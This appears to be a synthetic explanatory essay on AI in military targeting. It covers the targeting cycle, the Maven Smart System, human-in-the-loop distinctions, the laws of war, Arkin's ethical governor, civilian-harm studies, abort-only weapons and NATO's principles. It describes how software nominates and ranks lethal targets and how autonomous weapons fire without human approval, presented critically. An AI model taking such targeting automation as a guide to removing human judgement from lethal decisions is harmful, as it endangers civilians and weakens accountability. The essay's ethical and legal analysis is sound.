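# Ethical and humane use of AI in war: quality assurance, human judgement and the protection of life

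## How AI helps choose targets, and the rules it has to meet

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, with which weapon and when, and then checking the result. Computers have had a part in it for decades. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) notes that American air defence systems of the 1980s could fire on incoming missiles by themselves once their operators switched on that mode. Machine learning, which is software that learns patterns from large collections of examples, is a newer development. Armed forces now use it to spot vehicles in drone video, combine intelligence from many sources, propose targets and suggest which gun or aircraft should strike them. Israel has reportedly done so in Gaza, as have both sides in the Russia–Ukraine war, and the United States did so in its 2026 war with Iran.

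Attacks in which AI helps choose targets must follow the laws of war, like any other attack. These laws, also called international humanitarian law, are the treaties and customs that limit how armed forces may fight. People disagree about whether AI makes the laws easier or harder to follow, what kind of testing could show that a system is good enough, and how much of a decision to kill must stay with a person. The answers depend largely on which part of the work the software does.

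### The targeting cycle

Armies divide the targeting process in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarises the published doctrines in four phases. First, commanders set the aims of the campaign. Their staff then look for targets that serve those aims, draw up a list and choose a means of attack. Next, forces carry out the mission, which includes finding the target again on the day. Finally, analysts assess the damage. The phases overlap, and the process sometimes returns to an earlier phase, since a target that survived may go back on the list.

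AI is little used in the first phase so far, though wargaming software may indirectly influence the aims commanders set. It is used mostly in the second phase.

Choosing targets with AI starts with recognising objects. A computer-vision model is trained on images in which people have marked the tanks or launchers, then labels whatever resembles them in new footage. Such models typically give each label a score, and somebody has to choose the score above which the software reports a find. A low threshold catches more of the real launchers but also produces more false positives, such as lorries wrongly marked as launchers. Armies want the help anyway, because they film far more than they can watch. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It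 Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

A vehicle in a picture means little on its own, so the next step is to combine the picture with other sources, such as a radio intercept from the same yard, a radar track, a sighting from the week before or an informant's report. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's main targeting-AI project, told an interviewer that staff used to spend about 97 percent of their time collecting such data and 3 percent analysing it.

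The software can nominate targets from the combined data. Nominating a tank takes little more than recognising it, but nominating a person can take much more inference. Blanchard and Bruun describe systems that compare someone's pattern of life, such as daily movements and contacts, with the patterns of people already under suspicion, and flag the person if the two correlate. An analyst who doubts that a target is a tank can look at it, but a photograph doesn't show membership of an armed group, so checking that means going back through the same data that produced the nomination.

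Ranking comes next, and the order of the list affects which targets staff look at and which they never reach. The older method also has faults. In the American cycle for planning air strikes, which takes 72 hours from guidance to execution, staff spend about 24 hours developing, nominating and prioritising targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, report that staff mostly do this in spreadsheets and slides, and that the versions held by different headquarters come to differ. An outdated list can get civilians or friendly troops killed. A single shared database would remove that cause of error, with or without AI.

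Planners then match a weapon to the target, based on what the target is and what the commander wants done to it. Putting a building out of use for a day takes a different munition from destroying what is inside. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software can gather the facts about available bombs, aircraft, crews and tankers but can't replace the planners' judgement in choosing the weapon. They are more hopeful about using software for the later job of assigning aircraft to hundreds of missions, which they compare to scheduling parcel deliveries.

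Before approval, staff also estimate the harm to civilians, based on the weapon's blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. Militaries had software for these estimates long before the current wave of AI, but its models have often left out secondary explosions and the longer-term effects of a strike. Some commentators cited by Blanchard and Bruun expect AI to improve the estimates, for instance by mapping the critical infrastructure around a target.

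In the third phase, AI helps track the target until the attack. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a targeted person has arrived at a given place. In the fourth phase, AI helps analysts judge damage from images and sort through reports, and their findings inform the next target list.

The type of AI matters as well as the step in the targeting cycle. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the retired Army targeting officer Jesse Crifasi matches a method to each step of the Army's version of the cycle: decision trees for setting priorities (decide), deep learning for detection (detect), optimisation for pairing weapons with targets (deliver) and clustering for damage assessment (assess). Crifasi rules out some methods because nobody can explain their answers, and calls that a legal showstopper because a commander has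 to justify the strike. The article doesn't apply this demanding standard throughout, since the deep learning it recommends for detection is also notoriously hard to explain.

### Maven Smart System

The best-documented working example is Project Maven, which began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI to troops in the field. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took its place. The project's main product is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). A senior Pentagon official said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, including the reserves.

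Maven shows information from many data feeds on a map. The version that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, was using in 2024 had 179 feeds. When a vision model finds a possible target in live drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it and a person checks the label. If the user selects the target, the system proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and compares their time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program. CSIS quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, saying that staff used to do this across eight or nine systems and moved detections between them by hand.

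Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later. Analysts can ask them questions in ordinary English, and the models look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. An unnamed official at the agency that produces Maven's vision models credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. Until 2026 the language model was Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon then fell out with the company, which refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

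*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that, with Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. This comparison appears in almost every account of Maven. The study describes how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised the whole sequence of finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the ones they could not lawfully attack, ranking the rest and assigning them to firing units. They began with simple simulations and worked up to live rounds against practice targets.

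Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. This is reasonable evidence that the system saves a great deal of labour, even if the true ratio is somewhat below a hundred to one, but it is hardly any evidence about mistakes. The general who championed the project judged it by the efficiency of targeting, and practice ranges have no civilians living on them. The soldiers also noticed that the algorithms performed worse when the weather changed, and had to ask the developers to fix them.

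Army leaders hoped to go further and have firing units make a thousand good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split these decisions evenly, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

American forces used the system on a large scale in the war with Iran, striking 13,000 targets in 38 days by Stanley's count. On the first day they also bombed a school in Minab. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) puts the death toll there at at least 157.

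### In, on and out of the loop

Maven is a decision-support system. It analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the GGE on LAWS, a United Nations expert group on such weapons, uses the verbs "identify, select, and engage" in its draft characterisation. An autonomous weapon needn't contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons.

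A person who launches an autonomous weapon has decided in advance on a type of target, such as any radar of a certain model within a certain area, and the weapon then selects the individual targets. The user of a decision-support system decides about a particular radar at the time of the attack. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun point out, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. How much protection this gives depends on how often the person would notice the mistake.

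The usual shorthand for the human role is a "loop":

- With a human *in* the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each attack.
- With a human *on* the loop, the system attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With the human *out of* the loop, it selects and attacks targets with nobody approving or supervising.

The Patriot air defence system can switch between manual and auto-fire modes. In manual mode, the system picks out a target and the operator decides whether to fire at it. In auto-fire mode, the system fires by itself, and an operator who keeps watch is "on the loop".

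People use the terms loosely. Crifasi's article argues that commanders should be the final arbiters of lethal force and calls this "human-on-the-loop", but it is describing a human in the loop. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes supervised systems that an operator can override. Many people, including a four-star general, have believed that American policy requires a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the general, explaining that the policy had no such requirement, and the 2023 revision didn't add one. The U.S. Department of Defense asks for designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase broad enough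 to permit all three arrangements. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this update should treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that parts of the software behind Maven can run automatically to the point where an operator approves a target and the system connects everything from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet, so the human in the loop may contribute only one tap. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, find that Israel's reported systems are involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. Those are most of the functions that define an autonomous weapon, though the attack itself is left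 to people.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Having a person make the final decision does not guarantee that they have enough information or time to make it well. Many governments and campaigners therefore ask instead for meaningful human control, where people understand the system, can change what it does and are accountable for it.

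### Four rules and a lorry

Suppose a drone films a lorry with a long tube on its bed, parked in a yard behind a bakery. The software labels the lorry a rocket launcher and ranks it third on a list of forty possible targets.

*Distinction* is the rule that forces may attack only fighters and military objects, never civilians. If the tube is a drainage pipe, the lorry is a civilian object and nobody may attack it, whatever score the software gave it. So the commander first has to determine what the tube is.

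Even if the target really is a launcher, *proportionality* forbids attacking it when the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose twelve people are queuing outside the bakery. If the crew is about to fire on a town, the advantage of stopping them is large. If the launcher has broken down and has no rockets, the advantage is small, and the harm expected to the same twelve people weighs far more heavily against the strike. Software can count the people in the queue, but no treaty specifies how much harm to them would be justified by destroying a launcher. Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time.

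*Precautions* are all the feasible steps an attacker must take to check the target and reduce the harm. The commander could send a second drone for a view from the side, use a smaller warhead, or wait until the bakery shuts at noon. This duty applies even when the strike would pass the proportionality test. Twelve deaths might not be excessive if the launcher threatens hundreds, but an attack at half past eleven would still break the law if the launcher can't fire before evening and the commander would lose nothing by waiting until noon.

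The *principle of humanity* underlies the other three. It rules out suffering that serves no military purpose and requires humane treatment of people who are out of the fight. Suppose the missile wrecks the launcher and a crew member lies wounded beside it, unable to fight. Even if the damage-assessment software detects movement, reports the target as still active and puts it back on the list, the rule forbids a second strike aimed at the wounded soldier. Since 1899, treaties have also included the Martens Clause, which keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity where no specific rule covers their case. Lawyers disagree about how much legal force it has. Some interpret every other rule in light of it, so when it's unclear how long a wait is "feasible", they favour the longer one. Others regard it as an inspiration for the law with little force of its own.

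The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, holds that people, not machines, must make all these judgements. Its paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* therefore concludes that systems may need to inform decisions at "human speed", even where they could go faster. The committee accepts that quicker and wider analysis could help commanders to spare civilians. It treats any AI system that starts an attack directly, without passing advice to a person, as an autonomous weapon.

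### Two senses of "humane"

People who argue about humane warfare often mean different things by "humane". The word can describe the outcome of a way of fighting, when fewer people die and those caught up in it suffer less. It can also describe how someone makes a decision, if they have regard for the people at risk, take their deaths seriously and are prepared to hold back for their sake.

A commander who cares about the people queuing at the bakery is more likely to look for them, so care usually leads to fewer deaths. But a careful decision can also lead to more. Imagine two commanders deciding whether to strike the launcher. The first approves the strike after two seconds, without watching the video or thinking about the people at the bakery. The software has picked a small missile and a moment when the street is empty, so only the crew dies, but if it had missed the queue, nobody else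 would have caught the mistake. The second commander does what we would hope for from somebody with that power, spending 25 minutes on the same target, calling in the second drone and waiting for the queue to clear. In the 24th minute the launcher fires, and its rockets kill thirty people in a town across the front line.

An army could in principle adopt the first commander's habit across thousands of strikes and kill fewer civilians than before. People who care only about outcomes should welcome that, but those who think a person about to be killed is owed another person's attention would still have a reason to object, whatever the casualty figures. The two concerns also require different evidence. Investigators can roughly count the dead, but to learn how much thought went into a strike they need logs, timings and testimony from those who approved it.

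The law of war is meant to spare lives, but whether an attack is lawful depends largely on what the commander expected and what checks were feasible beforehand. An attack can therefore be lawful even if it kills many civilians, or unlawful even if it harms none.

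## The case that AI can save lives in war

Many civilians die in war because someone was frightened or angry, or misread what was on a screen. Some researchers think that software could prevent many of these deaths and that armies should try it. Their proposals range from robots that fire without human approval to programs that can only warn a person or call off an attack.

### Robots without fear or anger

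Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. In a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines deployed to Iraq, about 10 percent said they had mistreated noncombatants, for instance by hitting someone or damaging property unnecessarily. About 17 percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Mistreatment was about twice as common among those with high levels of anger.

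A robot does not act out of anger and, perhaps more importantly, does not need to protect itself. A soldier who waits to find out whether an approaching car carries a bomb may die, but a robot can wait because an army can accept the loss of a robot. The American record in Iraq suggests that waiting could spare many civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, report that US forces caused more than 500 civilian casualties at checkpoints and around convoys in the first half of 2005. Troops tended to open fire from much farther away than self-defence required.

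Arkin adds that robots could have better sensors than people and combine more sources of information before firing. They might also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin cites this as a likely factor when the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Emotions can also hold people back from killing, and a robot would lack this restraint as well as anger. Wilson (2025), a law lecturer, argues in *AI, war and (in)humanity* that empathy and caution limit violence, and that decisions to kill ought to be difficult. He also doubts that machines are more predictable than people, since nobody can fully explain their outputs. Arkin's own article offers some support for the first point, citing a study from the Second World War in which only 15 percent of 400 men had fired at the enemy during an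 engagement, though 80 percent had had the chance. Historians have disputed that figure, but if it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill spared many people, most of them enemy soldiers.

The argument about fear also applies better to some jobs than to others. It is strong for a sentry at a checkpoint but much weaker for staff who use a system like Maven in a distant headquarters, because nobody is shooting at them.

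### The ethical governor

Arkin's substitute for a soldier's restraint is a set of rules in software, the "ethical governor". The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the work grew out of a proposal that Arkin made to the US Army Research Office in 2006. The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons, and works as follows:

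1. The control software proposes an attack on a target.
2. The governor converts sensor readings and map data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital". One statement records whether the robot is certain enough of what the target is. People set the required level of certainty before the mission.
3. It compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. Some encode the laws of war and apply to every mission, while others encode the orders for this one. If the attack breaks even one, the governor vetoes it.
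4. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to destroy enemy convoys. Without one, it vetoes the attack even if no rule forbids it.
5. It searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that would destroy the target with the least harm to civilians and buildings. A table gives the most harm it may accept for a target of that importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. If every option exceeds the limit, it vetoes the attack.
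6. If the attack passes all these checks, the robot fires. After a veto, the governor reports which rule stood in the way.

Arkin's team tested this on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor vetoed the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural site. In another, an enemy convoy was close to a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill whoever was in the taxi. It approved the attack because the table allowed a low level of civilian harm for that target. The designers had made up the table's values for the demonstration. A working version would need real limits, which no treaty provides.

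The governor's design also assumes that the robot can tell fighters from civilians. In the simulation, the enemy's vehicles were already identified for the drone. If a real drone mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's, and nothing protected was nearby, the attack could pass all the governor's checks. Arkin lists this perception problem among the "daunting" ones that remain. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* considers Arkin's case for moral gains from autonomous weapons the most compelling, but even it calls parts of the design dated.

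### How armies kill civilians by mistake

Lewis and Ilachinski work for CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military, and they began by studying past deaths. CNA's analysts had first developed their method to study friendly fire. They reconstructed each incident from investigation reports, military records and press coverage, then looked for recurring causes. By 2022 they had examined about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen.

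In about half of the incidents in which civilians died in Afghanistan, there was no real target, because troops had mistaken the civilians for the enemy. American commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near a real target. More accurate bombs do not prevent mistakes of identity. Sometimes troops thought a person's appearance or behaviour was hostile. In other cases, they attached correct information about a fighter to the wrong person, for example when a drone crew lost track of one vehicle and followed another.

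In the other incidents, civilians died in attacks on real targets, but the attackers mostly hadn't expected to harm civilians. They hadn't seen the family inside the building, or someone walked into the area in the last seconds, or the strike set off stored explosives. Commanders had foreseen and accepted only a minority of the deaths. These mistakes are the best evidence for the humanitarian case, since the attackers might have held their fire if they had known more. The case applies only to armies that want to avoid such deaths, because a warning that a building is a hospital won't stop a force that is trying to hit hospitals.

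Some of the remedies needed no AI. After CNA's analysis in 2009, the international force in Afghanistan changed its orders on air strikes and checkpoints, and civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. Details mattered, such as the colour of the lasers soldiers used to warn drivers to stop. The lasers had been green, and some drivers took green to mean go. Commanders also banned warning shots after a few had hurt people. The ban increased the total harm because soldiers lost one of their few ways of getting a driver's attention. A later CNA review (2024) lists breakdowns in communication and command among the main failures behind civilian harm, and image recognition would do little about those.

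Lewis and Ilachinski think AI suits narrow, well-defined tasks, and suggest starting with four alerts. Software could warn an operator who has zoomed in on a target that other people are entering the area. It could flag changes since staff estimated the civilian harm, such as extra cars outside a house. It could also detect that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew began tracking, or flag a red cross that everyone has missed. They think AI is poorly suited to broader choices, such as whether to use snipers where a unit would normally call in an air strike.

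They test these ideas on the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed 10 civilians. The crew believed the driver of a car was a suicide bomber, but he was an aid worker whose car had stopped at his organisation's premises that day. Analysts routinely noted visits to suspicious places but had no similar process for innocent ones, so software that tracked both might have raised a doubt. An alert about bystanders might also have allowed more time.

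The second suggestion is weaker than it looks, because software watching the same drone video would also have missed the children at the scene. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) notes that they were outside the frame. The US Air Force's inspector general also found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed to the mistake, according to Marguiles (2025), in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*. A wider view might have shown the children, and crews in Afghanistan had learned years earlier to zoom out before firing.

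### Software that can only hold fire

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose putting a much smaller part of the moral decision into the weapon. People would still choose the target, but the missile would carry software that aborts the strike if it unexpectedly detects one of a few protected things, such as a red cross, a signal of surrender or the known location of a school. They call this "minimally just AI", or MinAI. Unlike "maximally just" systems such as Arkin's governor, MinAI doesn't have to work out whether an attack is permissible, and it never weighs lives against military advantage.

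*Developing a trusted human-AI network for humanitarian benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) describes the mistakes such a weapon could make. The strike goes ahead only if neither the operator nor the software detects anything protected. If the building is a hospital and the operator has missed this, the software may detect it and stop the strike. If the software misses it as well, the missile hits the hospital, as it would have without the software. If the building is an arms depot and the software wrongly detects a red cross, the depot survives.

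A system that nominates targets can fail in a worse way than one that vetoes attacks, such as MinAI. A false positive can put a family on a target list when nobody would otherwise have considered attacking them, in which case the army has created the danger by using the software. When MinAI misses a hospital, it fails to prevent harm from a mistake that someone else has already made. This is a strong moral reason to accept a higher error rate in a veto than in a nomination.

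Mistaken vetoes still do harm. Devitt and colleagues record this harm as a military objective not achieved, but civilians can also die if a rocket launcher left intact by the veto then fires on a town.

People may also become careless when they know the software is there. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency among the possible consequences of MinAI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff wrongly approve strikes on 2 of every 100 protected sites they review, and that the software catches three quarters of these mistakes. The number of sites hit falls from 2 to 0.5. If the staff become less careful and wrongly approve 10, then 2.5 sites are hit, more than when careful staff worked without the software. At this catch rate, the software does more harm than good once human mistakes rise more than fourfold. A smaller rise would be enough if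 the staff and the software tend to miss the same sites, and both could easily miss one marked with a torn, dusty red cross.

An enemy could also paint a red cross on an arms depot. Galliott and Scholz reply that the weapon reacts only to symbols its users did not expect, so staff who have identified the fake can still order the strike. Someone could instead disguise a real red cross with markings that confuse image recognition. The hospital would be no worse off than it is today, provided the operator hasn't come to rely on the software.

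### Hospitals, no-strike lists and Whiteflag

Armies already keep no-strike lists of places their forces may not attack. In 2015 American forces attacked a hospital in Afghanistan run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, although the hospital was on the list and had reported its location. Devitt and colleagues note that staff made that strike at short notice to defend troops on the ground, when there is less time to check lists. Painted symbols can also fail to protect a hospital, because a pilot using an infrared sensor, which doesn't show colour, may be unable to make out a red cross.

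The Whiteflag protocol is meant to give protected places a digital equivalent of the painted symbol. A hospital or aid convoy sends a message in a standard format that states what it is and where. The message goes onto a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls and nobody can secretly alter. Armies on both sides can check who sent it, and can't later deny that the warning existed. A clinic that moves into tents can update its own entry, so the lists needn't go out of date. Senders who fear an army will use their location to attack them can encrypt the message so that only chosen recipients can read it. Whiteflag doesn't need AI, but Devitt and colleagues propose using AI to compare its messages with drone video and witness reports.

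Most of these tools were still plans or prototypes when Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) and Devitt and colleagues (2023) described them:

| Tool | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Recognition of protected symbols in video | Australian forces had run field experiments by 2022 |
| Alerts about bystanders, changed scenes and swapped vehicles | Proposed in 2022 |
| Missiles that abort on seeing a protected site (MinAI) | Proposed in 2018; image-recognition demonstrations by 2023 |
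| Whiteflag | Software trials on a test network; level 5 of 9 on a scale of technical readiness by 2023 |
| Human Security Information System, for sending the locations of civilian sites to military systems | In development in 2023, led by the US aid agency USAID |
| C2IMERA, a US Air Force coordination program | In use; supported the 2021 evacuation from Kabul, but with very little AI |

The assessment of Whiteflag is not fully independent, because one of the paper's authors works for the foundation behind it. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no military trying to field tools to protect civilians. By contrast, the Pentagon expanded Maven from an experiment into a system with more than 100,000 users in under a decade.

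### Would the gains survive in practice?

Arkin compares robots that nobody has built with soldiers as they are. A fair test would give a real machine and a real soldier the same task and sensors, since better cameras and more information would help the soldier too. Arkin accepts part of this, and has suggested in Communications of the ACM that software could advise human soldiers on ethics. Arkin also treats the robots' superiority as something research has yet to establish. In IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*, Arkin is "not averse to a ban" but considers an outright ban premature while the technology might still save lives. That possibility is a good reason to continue the research, but it gives an army no reason to deploy such a robot now.

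This objection applies less to Lewis and Ilachinski's proposal, because their alerts would add to a person's judgement without replacing it. But their data show why people died in the past and don't include a trial in which an alert changed what an operator did. An operator who gets dozens of false alarms a day may also stop looking at them.

Even accurate software could lead to more deaths if armies use it to attack more often. If it halves the civilian deaths per strike but the number of strikes triples, total civilian deaths rise by half. In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) accepts that decision-support systems can help protect civilians but warns that their speed and scale may increase overall harm. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) points out that armies have often left lawful targets alone partly because they lacked the capacity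 to attack them all.

Supporters of protective AI have a good reply to part of this objection. It applies mainly to software that nominates targets, because a veto or a warning adds none to the list. Software that does routine work faster could also give commanders more time to check targets, if they chose to use it that way. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew who saw two figures digging in a road and thought they were burying a bomb. Nothing forced the crew to fire at once, so they flew round to look from another angle and saw two children. But Lewis and Ilachinski are unsure whether armies will choose to develop tools for protecting civilians. They note that armies bought precision-guided bombs to destroy targets more effectively, and that any protection for civilians was a side benefit.

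## The case for tested AI under a commander's judgement

Many governments have signed up to the position that armies may use AI in targeting if they have tested it properly and a responsible person makes the decision. This is more modest than Arkin's argument that a robot might one day replace a soldier's conscience, which few governments make. NATO's members adopted a version of this position in the alliance's first AI strategy in 2021, which also aims to speed up their use of AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts decision-support systems on stricter terms, which it set out in its comments on *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report it commissioned. It urges particular caution with software that recommends a course of action or predicts what people will do. A third version comes from REAIM, a series of international summits on responsible military AI that the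 Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023.

### Why the commander decides

The laws of war bind people. A court can try a commander, but not a program, for an unlawful attack, which is one reason the ICRC reserves legal judgements for people. If software reports with 85 percent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy tank and suggests artillery, the commander still has to decide whether an attack would be lawful. Commanders must also consider all the information available to them, and the ICRC thinks someone who relies on a single system's output is unlikely to have done so.

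Proportionality depends especially on the commander's own judgement, but the United States and some of its allies have tried to quantify it with a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may approve a strike without asking a higher headquarters. Dorsey warns that officers can come to treat this number as the legal test. Suppose the cutoff is five and a strike on a broken rocket launcher would probably kill four civilians. That is below the cutoff, but four deaths may well be excessive for a launcher that can't fire. Software that produces casualty estimates faster could make this mistake more common, and the first estimate a commander sees may also bias later judgements towards it.

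A second reason to leave the decision to commanders is that they know what the attack is for. Image-recognition software can identify a bridge, but the commander knows that the brigade needs to cross it next week. Some of the considerations are moral, and nobody could list them all in advance. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the old example of an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine. The soldier may be a lawful target, and software may identify him correctly, but a person looking at him might still wonder whether to shoot.

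The commander can also refuse the software's advice. For the ICRC, this means users must be able to question an output and disregard it, which requires time and another source of information to check it against. The institution must also tolerate refusals, because an operator who wrongly overrides the software will probably get the blame, while one who follows bad advice can blame the software.

Under this approach, testing establishes how far to trust the software's findings, and a person decides what to do about them. This doesn't require commanders to be better than software at everything. They may be worse at spotting vehicles, and they have often mistaken civilians for fighters without using AI.

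### Tracking and tracing

What the person has to contribute is harder to define. Campaigners and diplomats had been asking for "meaningful human control" for several years before Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a detailed philosophical account. They started from work on free will, in which philosophers ask what makes an action a person's own. On one view, people control what they do when they act through a process that responds to reasons and that they have made their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this into two conditions:

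- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances.
- **Tracing:** what the system does can be traced back to at least one person, among those who designed or use it, who has a proper moral understanding of it.

In the case of the suspected rocket launcher behind the bakery, the commander wants to destroy launchers that could fire tonight and to spare civilians. Tracking depends on how the system would respond if the facts behind those aims changed. If a queue forms outside the bakery, the recommendation to strike should change, or at least someone should get a warning. If a reliable report arrives that the launcher has no rockets, it should move down the target list. A program that ranks targets only by how closely they resemble launchers would do neither. The strike could still meet the tracking condition if staff watched the street and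 would hold fire if a queue formed, since the system can include the people and procedures around the software. If nobody watched, the strike would fail the condition even though a commander had approved it.

As an example of tracing, suppose the vision model tends to mistake drainage pipes for launch tubes in pictures taken from directly above. A commander can answer for the strike if they know about this flaw, know that the picture was taken from directly above, and understand what a mistake would do to the people in the street. But this knowledge may be split between people. The company's engineers may know about the problem with pipes but not where the army is using the model, while the officer who approves the strike knows about the bakery but not the problem with pipes. The strike then fails on tracing because nobody understands enough to answer for it.

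Neither condition requires a person to fire the weapon. Engineers usually think of control as a causal link between an operator and a machine. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts this with tracking, which is how closely a machine's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. A well-understood air defence system that fires by itself at missiles over an empty sea might therefore meet both conditions. Having a person approve every strike on a list might not satisfy either of them.

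The theory leaves some hard choices to whoever applies it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, a study of medical software, points out that designers have to decide whose moral reasons count, and which ones. A targeting system could respond perfectly to a commander who doesn't care about the queue. The word "relevant" is meant to exclude this, but an army would have to write down what is relevant, starting with the laws of war. Tracking also comes in degrees, and the theory doesn't specify how much is enough.

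### "Appropriate" judgement

American policy requires much less. The Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" doesn't require the software to respond to anyone's reasons, or anyone to understand the software. An officer who chose the type of target in the morning and never saw the lorry, or one who approved the strike in two seconds, might meet this standard if the Pentagon considered that level of judgment appropriate.

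The vagueness is there to allow different arrangements for different situations. A crew defending a ship against missiles has seconds to act and needs a different arrangement from staff planning to bomb a building days in advance. But the vagueness also gives outsiders little basis for calling any arrangement a violation.

NATO's wording is similar, but its members promise "appropriate levels of judgment and care", without the word "human", and then require clear human responsibility. Diplomats at the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have worked on a tighter phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which SIPRI lists as one of the two themes that received most attention in 2025. In the December 2025 draft, this judgement and control is meant to ensure that the use of the weapons complies with international law, including the rules on distinction, proportionality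 and precautions, which gives critics a standard for judging an arrangement.

### NATO's six principles

Judgement is only one part of what NATO's members have promised. They committed themselves to six principles, which cover an AI system from development through to use. Engineers could test some of these much more easily than others:

| Principle | What members promise | What a test could show |
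|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness | Development and use in line with national and international law | Whether built-in limits work, such as a ban on targets inside a marked zone; not whether a future strike will be lawful |
| Responsibility and accountability | Appropriate judgement and care, with clear human responsibility | Very little; an auditor can check that someone is named as responsible |
| Explainability and traceability | Systems that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Whether logs are complete, and whether users can predict the system's mistakes |
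| Reliability | Defined uses, with testing and assurance throughout the system's life | Error rates under the tested conditions |
| Governability | Ability to detect unintended consequences and switch the system off | Whether the off switch works and operators notice the faults that testers plant |
| Bias mitigation | Active steps to minimise unintended bias | Differences in error rates between groups, given good data; not which differences are acceptable |

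Reliability is the most testable of NATO's six principles, and the only one under which NATO mentions certification. A laboratory can measure how often a model mistakes a lorry for a launcher. The principle that puts a person in charge is the hardest to test, because no laboratory can measure whether a named officer will take enough care over a particular lorry two years later. Exercises with real staff would help, though people may behave differently when the targets are real. An alliance could therefore have extensive test results for a system and still know very little about how well people will judge its advice.

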